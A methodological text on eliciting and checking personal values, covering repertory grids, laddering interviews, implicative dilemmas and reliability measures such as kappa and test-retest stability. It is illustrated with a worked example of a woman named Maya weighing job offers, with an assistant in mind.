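A correlation between two rows measures whether the jobs that rate high on one construct also rate high on the other. Over all six elements, the correlation between free evenings and pride is 0.29, which suggests that the two go together slightly. Over the four real jobs alone, it is −1, the strongest possible conflict, and each extra point on free evenings comes with one point less on pride.

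The difference follows from the arithmetic. Both rows average 4. Subtracting 4 from both of a job's ratings and multiplying the results gives that job's product, which is negative when the job is above average on one construct and below average on the other. The products for the four real jobs are −1, −4, −4 and −1, which add up to −10. The ideal job adds 3 × 3 = 9 and the dreaded job adds (−3) × (−3) = 9, bringing the total to 8. Dividing by 28, the sum of squared deviations in each row, gives 0.29.

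The two imaginary jobs nearly always raise the correlation, because people tend to give an ideal job everything they want and a dreaded job none of it. The 0.29 therefore reflects both what Maya wishes for and what she has found in real jobs. The imaginary jobs help prompt constructs, and the ideal job is needed for measuring distances, but an analyst who wants to know which features conflict in practice should leave both imaginary jobs out of the correlation.

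The correlation of −1 is also fragile, because it is based on only four jobs. If Maya remembers a year in a map archive and rates it 6 on both constructs, the correlation over the five real jobs weakens to −0.52. The archive also shows that she can have both qualities in one job, which may be more useful to her than either correlation.

Baum found that groups can produce fairly similar constructs even when they compare different elements. Three groups of ten students compared different sets of 12 diagrams, and every group mentioned all the features that earlier experiments had shown to affect readability. But an individual student mentioned only about half of the features that came up, so this is weak evidence that one person's constructs would stay similar if the elements changed.

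### Why the grid needs a measure of priority

The distance between a job and the ideal job shows how far the job falls short overall. It is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each construct. The logistics company is 5 points short on evenings and 1 on pride, so its distance is √(25 + 1) = √26, or about 5.10. The cooperative is 1 point short on evenings and 5 on pride, which also gives √26, so the two offers are equally far from the ideal on these constructs.

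Clinicians use the same calculation to compare how people see themselves with how they would like to be. Wozniak and colleagues measured the distance between each woman's current self and her ideal self, once after admission and again around discharge. An alternative is to correlate the two columns. *Cognitive Measures*, a chapter on grid analysis, reports a correlation of −0.84 between Daniel's self and his ideal self, which it interprets as very low self-esteem. This method doesn't work for Maya's grid, because her ideal job has a 7 in both rows and a correlation is undefined when one column doesn't vary.

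The distances give equal weight to evenings and pride, although Maya never said they were equally important. Hinkle, who invented laddering, also devised a way to find out which constructs matter more to a person. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications* describes how the interviewer presents two constructs at a time and asks on which one the person would rather stay the same if they had to change on the other. The interviewer might ask Maya, "Suppose you had to give up either free evenings or work you are proud of. Which would you keep?" After she has compared every pair, the construct she chose to keep most often ranks first, and its preferred pole is the one she would give up last.

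The method includes a check on Maya's answers. If she would keep evenings over pride, and pride over a good salary, she should also keep evenings over salary. If she chooses salary, the interviewer should ask what she had in mind. Perhaps she pictured losing all five evenings a week when she compared them with pride, but only one when she compared them with salary. Ten constructs make 45 pairs, so an interviewer with little time may prefer to compare only the constructs on which the options differ.

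Suppose Maya would keep her evenings, and the analyst counts them double by multiplying their squared gap by two. The distance for the logistics company becomes √(2 × 25 + 1) = √51, and for the cooperative √(2 × 1 + 25) = √27:

| Job | Distance from ideal, equal weights | Distance from ideal, evenings counted double |
|---|---|---|
| Present job | 4.47 | 4.90 |
| Offer A: logistics | 5.10 | 7.14 |
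| Offer B: cooperative | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Past job: railway | 4.47 | 6.00 |

The cooperative is now clearly the better offer. Hinkle's comparison gives only a ranking, though, and the analyst chose the factor of two. Any weight above one puts the cooperative ahead of the other offer, but the exact weight matters if Maya could also keep her present job. That job is closer to the ideal than the cooperative unless evenings count more than three times as much as pride, and the ranking doesn't show whether they do.

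The present job's advantage also depends on the formula. Each of the four real jobs falls a total of 6 points short of the ideal, but squaring the gaps makes one large gap count for more than two moderate ones. Maya might prefer a job that is excellent in one respect to one that is middling in both, so an assistant should ask her before recommending that she stay in her present job.

### Implicative dilemmas

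Sometimes a change that a person wants is tied to a change they don't want. The psychologist Guillem Feixas and his colleagues call this an implicative dilemma and look for it in grids. For example, a timid man who wants to be more outgoing may resist the change because he sees outgoing people as selfish and is proud of being sensitive. Researchers have found at least one such dilemma in the grids of about a third of people who weren't in therapy and about half of those who were.

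Feixas and Saul (2000), in *A note on Implicative Dilemmas*, call a construct discrepant if the person's present self and ideal self are at opposite poles, as with "timid / outgoing", and congruent if both are at the same pole, as with "sensitive / selfish". The two constructs form a dilemma if the present pole of the discrepant one correlates with the valued pole of the congruent one at 0.20 or more. OpenRepGrid uses a stricter default of 0.35.

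The same analysis works for Maya if her present job replaces the present self and her ideal job replaces the ideal self. On pride, her present job scores 3 and her ideal job scores 7, on opposite sides of the midpoint, so she wants a change. On evenings, they score 5 and 7, on the same side, so she has something to protect. Maya has a dilemma because, in the four real jobs, more pride always comes with less free time.

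This result depends on how the analyst sets up the test. The correlation is positive over all six elements, so the dilemma disappears if the analyst includes them all. OpenRepGrid can leave out the self and the ideal, but Maya's grid would still include the dreaded job, and the correlation would be only −0.13. The package also offers a second rule for classifying constructs. Under this rule, a construct on a seven-point scale is congruent only if the two ratings differ by at most one point. Maya's ratings for evenings differ by two, so she has no dilemma under that rule, whichever elements the analyst includes.

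Because so much depends on technical choices, it is safer to treat a dilemma in a grid as a reason to ask another question. The interviewer can take one from Hinkle's implications grid and ask directly whether a change on one construct would be likely to bring a change on another, instead of inferring the link from ratings. The interviewer could ask Maya, "If you moved to a job you were proud of, would you expect to lose your evenings?"

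If she answers yes, the assistant has learned that two of her values are linked in a dilemma, which a list of separate scores can't show. Maya and Owen could both give pride and free evenings top marks, though Owen has had several jobs that offered both and sees no conflict. Their scores would be identical, but only Maya would hesitate over a job because it sounded rewarding. Schwartz's circle also predicts conflicts between values, but it predicts the same ones for everyone.

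The link may also be wrong, since Maya's belief that rewarding work takes up evenings is based on a handful of jobs. An assistant could look for jobs that offer both pride and free time before asking her to choose between them.

### Using a person's projects as the rows

Personal Projects Analysis, which the psychologist Brian Little introduced in 1983, produces a similar table from what a person is trying to do. Respondents list their current projects, large and small, and choose about ten as the rows. The columns are questions such as how important the project is, how enjoyable it is, and how well it fits the person's values. Macmillan's *try this chapter 11*, an exercise for psychology students based on this research, describes how people name their projects in their own words and then rate them on numerical scales.

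Part of Maya's table, with ratings from 0 to 10, might look like this:

| Project | Importance | Enjoyment | Fit with my values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a flat | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Be at home when Dad rings | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Help my brother pay off his debts | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Maya supplied the distinctions in her grid, and two of the jobs came from the decision itself. In the projects table, she supplies the rows but the researcher usually supplies the columns, so the table is less useful for finding the terms she thinks in and better at showing where her effort goes. It can also include matters that a grid about jobs would miss, such as her brother's debts.

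Little's method can include a second table, in which respondents rate how much each project helps or hinders each of the others. Maya would probably say that paying her brother's debts hinders buying a flat. An assistant would need to know that before it helped her answer his request for a loan. It should also ask about the middling 5 she gave that project for how well it fits her values, since she may be helping him mostly out of guilt.

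### Distinctions that are not values

The main objection to using a grid for values is that constructs are only distinctions. Maya can tell jobs with a canteen from jobs without one and not care which she gets. Even constructs about people are mostly not about values. Wozniak and colleagues sorted their respondents' constructs with a standard scheme of eight categories, only one of which is "values/interests". Bourne and Jankowicz use the word "values" only for the constructs at the top of a person's system, which are more central to that person and cover many specific constructs.

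Yorke (1983), in *The Repertory Grid*, raises a more basic problem. He used grids with 14 new science teachers and came to doubt the data he was collecting. He argues that short labels can't convey what respondents mean, and that pairing a particular element with a particular construct affects the rating in ways that undermine the method. For example, Maya might be proud of the railway job because it was difficult and of the logistics job because villagers would get their medicines. Her ratings of 5 and 6 would then measure two kinds of pride on one scale. Yorke concludes that researchers should collect fuller accounts in people's own words. A less drastic remedy is for the assistant to store Maya's explanation beside each rating, which takes very little extra work.

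Defenders of the grid can answer the main objection by adding two steps. Marking the preferred pole of each construct removes distinctions that Maya is indifferent to, and Hinkle's comparison ranks the rest by priority. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*, Hinkle argued that the more abstract a construct is, the more a person resists changing it. The constructs Maya would give up last are therefore a sensible place to look for her values.

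This is a good answer, but it implies that a grid of ratings is only the start of eliciting someone's values. Ranking shows that something matters but not why, and a person may defend a means as firmly as an end. Laddering can supply the reason. If Maya's reason turns out to be her father's call at seven, a job with late calls might suit her after all, as long as nobody needs her between seven and eight.

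## Asking why: laddering from preferences to values

When the interviewer asks Maya why free evenings matter, she starts with wanting to have dinner with her eight-year-old daughter, rather than with her father's call. Her daughter hasn't come up until now because the questionnaire had no place for a particular person and the grid compared jobs. In a laddering interview, the interviewer next asks why those dinners matter, and keeps asking why until Maya has nothing to add.

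### Hinkle's interview

Hinkle's respondents first produced ten constructs by comparing themselves with two people they knew. For each construct, the interviewer asked which pole the respondent preferred and why. The answer became a new construct, with its own opposite and preferred pole, and the interviewer asked why again. According to the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, laddering has no formal instructions, and ladders usually end in a statement of values.

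Dvoinin, Kopeyko and colleagues (2025), in *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system*, used the method with 65 people in Russia, some with schizophrenia and some without. They wanted to know whether religious faith helps patients keep an organised set of values. Their interview went like this:

1. The participant produces a construct by comparing three cards, as for a repertory grid. The cards come from a set of 16, with statements such as "Live creatively" or "Seek to be with God".
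2. The interviewer asks which pole of this construct is more important to the participant.
3. The interviewer asks "Why is it so important for you to…?" and repeats the question about each answer.
4. The ladder ends when the participant can't or won't go on, or repeats an answer from lower down.
5. After laddering all the constructs, the interviewer asks for the opposite of the last answer on each ladder.

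Participants then rated all 16 statements on the constructs at the tops of their ladders. The whole examination took three and a half to four hours on average.

An interviewer working for an assistant would need to adapt this procedure. The cards already named values, so participants started near the top of their ladders, but an assistant also needs the lower steps that connect a value to an actual task. The stopping rule also doesn't distinguish between a respondent who can't go on, who may have reached something she values for its own sake, and one who won't, who may be tired or embarrassed. The interviewer can note which it was in a few seconds.

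The psychologist Robert Neimeyer devised a variant called dialectical laddering for constructs on which a respondent prefers neither pole, as Maya may with "talkative office / silent office".

### From features to values

Consumer researchers use laddering to find out why people buy things. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, sort the answers into three levels. Attributes are features of the product, consequences are what those features do for the buyer, and values are the reasons the consequences matter. One woman's ladder about snacks ran from a flavoured chip to its strong taste, then to eating less, not getting fat, having a better figure and, at the top, self-esteem. Without the steps in between, the link between flavouring and self-esteem would seem far-fetched.

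For Maya, the jobs take the place of the products. Her first ladder has an attribute at the bottom, two consequences and a value:

evenings free → dinner with my daughter → she can count on me → being dependable

How far a ladder gets depends on where it starts. In a study of fast-food restaurants, customers who compared three restaurants at a time gave distinctions such as hamburgers versus chicken, and asking why didn't lead to anything personal. The researchers then asked about particular occasions. A mother, for example, might imagine wanting to stop for lunch on the way home from shopping with her young children. Maya, likewise, will probably say more about an ordinary Tuesday in term time than about jobs in general.

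Reynolds and Gutman find that a respondent can usually name only 10 to 12 distinctions for a type of product. The interviewer can choose which of these to ladder, or have the respondent rate their importance and ladder the highest-rated ones. For a value profile, the respondent's ratings are better, because otherwise the interviewer would decide which of her values come up.

Asking why can also distinguish people whose preferences look the same. In *Maize variety traits for different needs*, Garcia-Medina, Kilwinger and colleagues (2026) interviewed 82 smallholders in Kenya about maize seed. Women and men preferred similar features but gave different reasons.

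### Two ladders that meet

Maya also prefers a short commute. It gets her home by six, and she wants to be home by six so that she can have dinner with her daughter. From there the second ladder repeats the first. The analyst lists every direct link and counts how often she mentioned it:

| From | To | First ladder | Second ladder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings free | Dinner with my daughter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
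| Short commute | Home by six | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Home by six | Dinner with my daughter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dinner with my daughter | She can count on me | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| She can count on me | Being dependable | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Maya mentioned five different links a total of seven times. Many analysts also count indirect links, such as the one from "evenings free" to "being dependable", which would add eight more.

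The map looks like an upside-down Y. "Being dependable" is at the top, with "she can count on me" below it and "dinner with my daughter" below that. The line then splits into two branches, one leading directly to "evenings free" and the other through "home by six" to "short commute". An assistant can use the map to judge features that Maya never mentioned. If a third employer offers free evenings but holds its daily meeting at half past five, the assistant can see that Maya might not get home in time for dinner with her daughter.

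### Why one person's map needs no cutoff

Researchers usually pool many people's ladders. They give similar answers a common label, count the links between labels in a table called an implication matrix, and draw a hierarchical value map. A map with every link would be unreadable, so they leave out links mentioned fewer times than a set cutoff. *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) quotes Reynolds and Gutman's guideline that with 50 respondents and 125 ladders, a cutoff of four mentions typically keeps up to two-thirds of all the links.

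It kept far fewer in Kilwinger and van Dam's own study of 31 Ugandan banana farmers. The farmers explained where they preferred to get planting material, and their ladders contained 420 different direct links, 60% of them from a single farmer each. The result also depended on whether the analysts counted mentions, so that one farmer could add several to the same link, or counted farmers. They chose cutoffs that gave maps of nearly equal size:

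| What the analysts counted | Cutoff | Links on the map | Values on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 6 | 53 of 420 | 15 of 25 |
| Farmers | 4 | 51 of 420 | 6 of 25 |

The same interviews therefore produced a map with 15 values or one with six. Kilwinger and van Dam find that many published studies don't report which method they used.

None of this carries over to one respondent, because a cutoff separates links that many people share from links that only a few mention. If the analyst counts people, every link in Maya's table scores one. If the analyst counts mentions and sets the cutoff at two, the map loses free evenings and the commute, so nothing left on it connects to a job. The links at the top score two only because two ladders passed through the same links, which doesn't show that they matter more to her. The sensible filter for one person is to show Maya the map and ask which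 links are wrong.

### Open interviews and fixed boxes

In soft laddering, respondents talk freely and the interviewer works out the ladders from what they say. In hard laddering, respondents must build one ladder at a time, with each answer more abstract than the last, often on a paper or online form. A typical form has 39 boxes, for three attributes, up to three consequences of each, and up to three reasons why each consequence matters. Forms are cheap and need no trained interviewer, so they suit large samples.

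Forms suit a single respondent less well. Maya's free evenings also let her take her father's call at seven, so her first ladder forks. A form with room for one reason would record either her daughter or her father. A form with three boxes might prompt her to think of a third reason just to fill the last one. The Ugandan interviewers used soft laddering, and when a farmer gave several reasons, they followed up each one separately. This produced an average of 16 ladders per farmer from seven attributes.

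Grunert and Grunert, who discussed the two approaches in 1995, also observed that people jump back and forth between concrete and abstract answers. An open interview can at least record these jumps. They pointed out that laddering infers a straight line from what may be a much larger network of ideas.

The choice of method may also have affected research on whether people's reasons form a hierarchy. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) reviewed studies that had reached conflicting conclusions and reclassified some of the coded answers. They argue that the conflict appears to come from studies that broke the method's basic assumptions, and they single out some forms of hard laddering. Reynolds was defending a method he helped create, though he and Phillips also call for more validation of both approaches. For an assistant, a form is probably most useful for checking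 an old ladder. The main reason to build ladders with forms was cost, which matters less if a chatbot can conduct the open interview competently.

### Do ladders show a hierarchy?

Laddering assumes that each answer is more fundamental than the one before. The best evidence for this comes from *Snakes versus ladders* (Neimeyer et al., 2001), which reports laddering interviews with 103 university students. The students needed more steps to reach a core theme when the starting point was more concrete. They rated answers higher on the ladder as more important than lower ones, found them harder to put into words and took longer to give them. The higher answers were also more often about purpose and meaning, and the lower ones about more superficial attitudes and interests.

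People who make up a reason on the spot would also take longer and struggle for words, so those results have another possible explanation. The number of steps is more convincing because it suggests the answers have a rough order that doesn't depend on where the interviewer starts.

Hinkle's own data, from the implications grids of 28 respondents, are less favourable. If laddered constructs stand above the ones they came from, implications should run mainly from the lower constructs to the higher ones. Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016), in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, tested this with the strict rule that if A implies B and B implies C, A must imply C. On average, implications from lower to higher constructs were no more common than those from higher to lower. Bell and colleagues conclude that the laddered constructs were not necessarily superordinate.

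Asking "Why is that important to you?" may itself create much of the order that laddering finds. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) point out in *Means-End Relations* that the question pushes respondents towards abstract answers and gives them no chance to say that a link also runs the other way. Even so, in one study of people trying to lose weight, respondents linked looks to self-esteem about as often as they linked self-esteem to looks. In two studies of their own, van Rekom and Wierenga found that links tended to run both ways, and they recommend treating the results as a network.

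The weight-loss figures are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem, because they combine many people's answers. If half the dieters thought that looking better raises their self-esteem and the other half thought that higher self-esteem makes them look better, the pooled table would show a two-way link that no individual had described. But individuals can reason in circles too. Some Ugandan farmers wanted to expand their farms to make more money, and farmers commonly put profits back into the farm. Kilwinger and van Dam suspect that such circles are natural for producers, who routinely invest to earn money they can invest again.

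An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute if it knows which steps Maya would accept a substitute for. The interviewer can ask, "If your daughter could count on you at breakfast instead, would you still want the dinners?" If Maya says no, the dinners are a means, and a job with late calls and free mornings could suit her. If she says yes, she values the dinners for themselves, even though they sit in the middle of her ladder, so an assistant that saved only the top answer would lose something she cares about.

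### Missing and invented reasons

According to Reynolds and Gutman, respondents get stuck for two main reasons. Either they have never thought about the question, or it has become too personal. In the first case, the interviewer can ask what would happen without the thing in question. Suppose Maya can't explain why it matters that her daughter can count on her. If the interviewer asks "What would happen if she couldn't?", Maya may reply "She'd stop telling me things", a consequence the direct question missed. It can also help to return to a particular occasion.

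When a question is too personal, respondents may fall silent, say "I don't know", reword their previous answer or criticise the interview. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking how other people might feel, or making a note and coming back later. They also say interviewers can reveal something personal about themselves, "typically fabricated", though they call this the most dangerous option. Nobody building a value profile should do this, because the user has to be able to trust whoever asks the questions.

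Torres, Riba and Freeman (2015), in *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools*, adapted these techniques for interviews with managers, consultants and academics. Their list includes asking about the past and staying silent. Ten interviews produced 84 ladders. The techniques get people talking, but we can't tell from the number of ladders how many of the reasons existed before the interviewer asked. Having to give reasons can also change what people prefer.

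Respondents who are making up an answer may drift from one subject to another, often with pauses and unfinished sentences. Korenini (2012), in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*, gives the example of drifting from the weight of ski equipment to the weather up north. When this happens, the interviewer should return to the last answer that fitted.

Korenini also developed a numerical check he calls consistent laddering. Respondents rate the elements on every new construct, and a computer program compares the ratings at neighbouring steps of the ladder. Suppose Maya has linked dinner with her daughter only to free evenings and hasn't mentioned her commute. In her grid she rated her present job 5 for free evenings, the logistics company 2 and the cooperative 6. If nothing else affects dinner, her ratings for dinner should be about the same, but she gives 5, 2 and 3. The cooperative's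 lower rating suggests that something else, such as the commute, also affects dinner.

The program measures the mismatch by cubing the gaps, adding them up and taking the cube root, so that one large gap stands out. Maya's gaps are 0, 0 and 3, which gives 3. The maximum, a gap of six points for every job, is about 8.65, so her error is roughly 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because of this mismatch, the interviewer asks what else affects dinner, and Maya mentions for the first time that the cooperative's office is ninety minutes away. The commute is a serious drawback of the job that came out best in her scores.

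In Korenini's example, a teacher of Slovene compared four textbooks. Ordinary laddering stopped after five constructs because every ladder ended at "an efficient way of learning the language", and she thought it was obvious why that was good. The interviewer asked what she meant by efficient, and she replaced the word with four more specific constructs, such as learning phrases easily. She could then say that students would find it easier to act independently and to socialise. The finished network had 17 constructs.

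This is one interview by the method's inventor, and it doesn't show that the 12 extra constructs influence which textbook she picks. The ratings also add work, and Korenini says such interviews can take more than two hours. But asking what a vague word means doesn't require software.

A respondent's omissions are harder to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who use little pesticide. One group says this saves money and protects their health, while the other mentions only money. The second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm it, or may farm organically and never think about pesticides. If Maya never mentions pensions, an assistant shouldn't conclude that she doesn't care about security. It could tell her that the two employers' pensions differ and see whether she reacts.

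### Recoding "being dependable"

To compare Maya with other people, an analyst has to replace her words with a standard label. "Being dependable" would probably go under Schwartz's benevolence: dependability, where her centred questionnaire score is +0.80. Another coder might choose benevolence: caring because of "she can count on me", so even this step needs a check on whether coders agree.

Kilwinger and van Dam distinguish coding, which groups different wordings of one idea, from condensing, which groups different ideas under a broader one. When they condensed "traditional cultivar" and "improved cultivar" into "cultivar type", their map gained links from cultivar type to disease resistance and to how well the plants adapt to their environment. But the map no longer showed that farmers liked traditional bananas for their taste and long life and improved ones for their big bunches. Filing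 Maya's answer under benevolence also condenses it. Her answer can then be compared with Owen's, but it loses the details about her daughter and the dinners, and every link to a job.

The label also substitutes Schwartz's meaning of the word for hers. The treatment manual *Dilemma-focused intervention for unipolar depression* warns therapists about this problem and recommends laddering down, which means asking for concrete signs, such as how one can tell that someone is happy. The interviewer can ask Maya, "How does your daughter know she can count on you?" Maya says, "If I say I'll be home, I'm home."

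That answer changes the advice. Maya could work late every Tuesday without letting her daughter down, as long as they both knew in advance, but she couldn't accept a phone that might ring on any evening. The assistant should therefore ask the logistics company whether it can keep its calls to set nights. The assistant would never have thought to ask this from a score of +0.80.

The label "benevolence" could also mislead the assistant about the loan, because it covers Maya's brother too and her ladder mentions only her daughter. The interviewer would have to ask about him separately.

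## Checking that the answers are stable

Maya's value profile now contains scores, constructs and ladders, each from a single sitting. On another day she might have answered differently, and another analyst might have filed her ladder under a different value. Psychologists check for these problems in three ways. Internal consistency measures how closely answers to questions about the same thing agree, test-retest correlation measures how closely people's results on two occasions match, and coder agreement measures how often two people give the same answers the same labels. For a record in Maya's own words, the retest matters most. Coder agreement matters only where someone has translated or matched her words, and internal consistency mostly doesn't apply.

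### Questions that should agree

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. If a scale has k questions with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). It rises when the questions correlate more strongly, but also when there are more of them.

Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated alphas for the PVQ-RR, the portrait questionnaire that Maya filled in, among 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The average alpha for the 19 values was 0.70. With three portraits per value, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between portraits. Six portraits with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.82. The four broad groups of values had a higher average alpha, 0.84, probably largely because each combines 9 to 18 portraits.

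Humility had the lowest average alpha, at 0.47, followed by personal security at 0.58 and achievement at 0.60. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found 0.47 for humility among 9,590 people in China. In that study, alpha for benevolence-dependability, where Maya's "being dependable" would probably go, was only 0.55 overall but 0.64 among people aged 31 to 40.

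Very short scales can be much less reliable. *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food consumers, used two questions for most values and reports alphas of 0.07 for conformity and 0.01 for tradition. Anyone who shortens a questionnaire to spare users effort should check that the shorter version is still reliable.

A low alpha doesn't show that answers are unstable. Someone may recognise herself in one humility portrait but not the other two, and give the same answers next month. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that similar questions may never capture humility well, but that the score may still predict attitudes and behaviour.

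Alpha also depends on differences between people, so it can't be calculated from Maya's ratings of 5, 6 and 5 for self-direction alone. It would be the wrong measure for a repertory grid even in a large group. Yorke rules it out because a grid's constructs differ in content and so can't be split into comparable halves. "Leaves my evenings free" and "work I am proud of" are useful to an assistant because they pick out different things. If all of Maya's constructs agreed, the interviewer would have learned only one thing from them.

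### Agreement between coders

In their study of Ugandan banana farmers, Kilwinger and van Dam had two researchers code the ladders independently and go back to the transcripts where they disagreed. This is a sensible way to get good labels, but the agreed labels don't show how often the coders differed, so someone should count the disagreements before the coders resolve them.

Suppose two coders file 20 of Maya's answers under three of Schwartz's values and agree on 15, or 75%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. One coder chose benevolence 10 times, self-direction 6 times and security 4 times, and the other chose them 10, 5 and 5 times. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 37.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond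 chance, which gives (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.6.

An assistant that stores "If I say I'll be home, I'm home" word for word needs no coder. Comparing two interviews does require coding, because someone has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Coders can also agree perfectly about a bad transcript. If the interviewer suggested the word "freedom" to Maya, both coders will still record it.

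### What happens when people answer again

Retests of Schwartz's values show moderate to high stability, depending on the interval. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) cites correlations of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years in people with no particular life changes. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz’s Theory* (Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues, 2024) reports one-year correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 for a 17-item scale that measures four broad groups of values. None of these figures is for the PVQ-RR, so they are only a rough guide to how stable Maya's scores are.

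A high correlation shows only that people stayed in roughly the same order, which they would do even if everyone's score rose by a point.

Yorke argues that grids have no single reliability because each has its own elements and constructs. Researchers have instead looked at whether people produce the same constructs again, whether they rate the elements the same way, and whether the constructs relate to each other as before. In early studies that Yorke reviews, Hunt found that about 70% of students' constructs were the same when they worked from two different lists of people. Fjeld and Landfield retested students after two weeks and found correlations near 0.80, whether the students named the same people or different ones the second time.

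The relations between a person's constructs can stay similar for a year. For *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, Smith (2000) interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times, about six months apart. The coefficient of convergence, which compares how closely each pair of constructs is related in two grids, averaged 0.77 over 12 months.

Smith also found a correlation of 0.87 for intensity, which measures how strongly a person's constructs correlate overall. Intensity is a structural measure, like those studied in *The stability of structural measures derived from repertory grids* (Feixas, Moliner and colleagues, 1992). Such measures describe the pattern of ratings in a grid, not the wording of its constructs. Maya could replace every construct and keep the same intensity, so an assistant can't use intensity to tell whether her values have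 stayed the same.

| What the researchers compared | Respondents | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values, 40 portraits (Bardi and colleagues) | 811 pupils, average age 15 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Four broad groups, 17 items (Lechner and colleagues) | Members of a large survey panel | 1 year | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Relations between constructs (Smith) | 20 teachers | 12 months | 0.77 on average |
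| Constructs produced again (Fjeld and Landfield, in Yorke) | Students | 2 weeks | About 0.80 |

The table doesn't show that grids are more stable than questionnaires. The questionnaire figures measure whether people keep the same position relative to one another, while Smith's figure compares each teacher with themselves.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Over all the grid studies he reviewed, Yorke puts the typical figure at about 0.60, but in one two-week study individuals ranged from −0.56 to 0.93. He also traces a widely quoted figure of 0.95, after an average of nearly eight months, to a study by Sperlinger, who calculated it from averages over the whole group. When Sperlinger compared each of 18 people's grids with their own earlier one, the average correlation was 0.57, and four people scored between −0.06 and 0.18. We therefore can't infer from a high group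 figure that Maya's own answers are stable.

These results don't carry over to a card sort or the Valued Living Questionnaire, so anyone who relies on either for one user should have that user repeat it. The questionnaire's two ratings need separate checks. Maya's importance ratings should hold from one fortnight to the next, but the other rating covers how she acted in the past week, so it may change just because her week was different.

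Suppose a person doing a card sort picks her top five cards from 83, and when she repeats the sort later, she picks three of the same five. Chance alone would give her 0.3 matching cards on average (5 × 5 / 83), so three is a strong result. The two cards that dropped out may have been nearly tied with the two that replaced them. The interviewer can check this by showing her all seven cards together. When a model infers values from chats, the inference needs to be repeated as well.

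### Comparing Maya's two grids

Two months after the first grid, an interviewer elicits constructs from Maya again, using the same jobs and without showing her the earlier answers. She gave 8 constructs the first time and gives 7 now, and 5 match, so 5/8, or 62.5%, of the first set recur. To account for the two new constructs as well, the analyst divides the matches by the number of different constructs over both sittings, which is 8 + 7 − 5 = 10. This gives an overlap of 5/10, or 0.5.

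Both numbers depend on what counts as a match. One of the five pairs might be "leaves my evenings free" and "lets me be home for dinner". Maya may say these are different, because she could eat with her daughter and still take calls at nine. Then only four constructs match, and the results fall to 50% and 4/11, or 0.36. It is best to have someone else match the constructs before asking Maya, since she may want her two sets of answers to look consistent.

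The overlap can't show whether a missing construct has stopped mattering or just didn't come to mind. Once Maya has finished, the interviewer can read her the three missing constructs and ask whether each still matters to her. If she no longer cares about "talkative office / silent office" but insists that she still wants work she is proud of, only the office construct should be removed from the profile.

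A high overlap doesn't prove that the record is good either, because someone can leave out the same thing twice. Keeping control of a class worries most new teachers, yet only two of the 27 grids that Yorke collected from his 14 science teachers had a construct about it. One of the two seems to have come up because of noise from the laboratory next door. When Yorke repeated the grid with this teacher in a quiet room, the construct didn't come up, although the teacher had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. The teacher later said that he had serious discipline problems.

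To compare ratings, the analyst needs the same constructs both times, so Maya also rates her four real jobs again on two of the original ones:

| Construct | Present job | Logistics | Cooperative | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves my evenings free / eats my evenings | 5, then 5 | 2, then 1 | 6, then 6 | 3, then 4 |
| Work I am proud of / work I just get through | 3, then 4 | 6, then 6 | 2, then 3 | 5, then 5 |

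Yorke recommends comparing the tables cell by cell. Maya's ratings moved by 4 points in total. The most they could have moved is 36 points, which is the sum of each rating's distance from the farther end of the seven-point scale (4 for a rating of 5, 5 for a rating of 2). Her stability is therefore 1 − 4/36, or 0.89. The teachers Yorke studied had median stabilities of 0.75 and 0.81 when they repeated their ratings after about four days.

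The answers are less stable than these figures suggest. If Maya had filled in the second table at random, she would still have scored about 0.54 on average, because random ratings often land near the old ones. A cell-by-cell stability of 0.75 therefore indicates much less consistency than a correlation of 0.75 would.

This cell-by-cell index can handle blank cells and isn't distorted much by one big mistake. In one of Yorke's grids, the respondent had almost certainly reversed the scale for one construct the second time. Removing that construct raised the coefficient of convergence from 0.49 to 0.96, but raised the cell-by-cell index only from 0.84 to 0.89. It is worth checking for a reversed scale before deciding that someone's outlook has changed.

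### How far a score has to move

With questionnaire scores, an analyst can estimate how large a change has to be before error becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose centred scores for self-direction in action have a standard deviation of 0.8 across people, and a short retest gives a correlation of 0.7. The calculation has three steps:

1. The typical error in one score is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.44.
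2. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is 0.44 × √2, or about 0.62.
3. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of the changes that error alone produces are smaller than 1.96 × 0.62, or about 1.2 points.

Maya first rated the three portraits 5, 6 and 5. Suppose she now rates them 4, 5 and 5, and her average over all the portraits stays the same. Her centred score drops from +1.13 to +0.47, a change of about 0.67, which could easily be noise. If she instead rated all three portraits 4, her score would drop by 1.33, just past the threshold.

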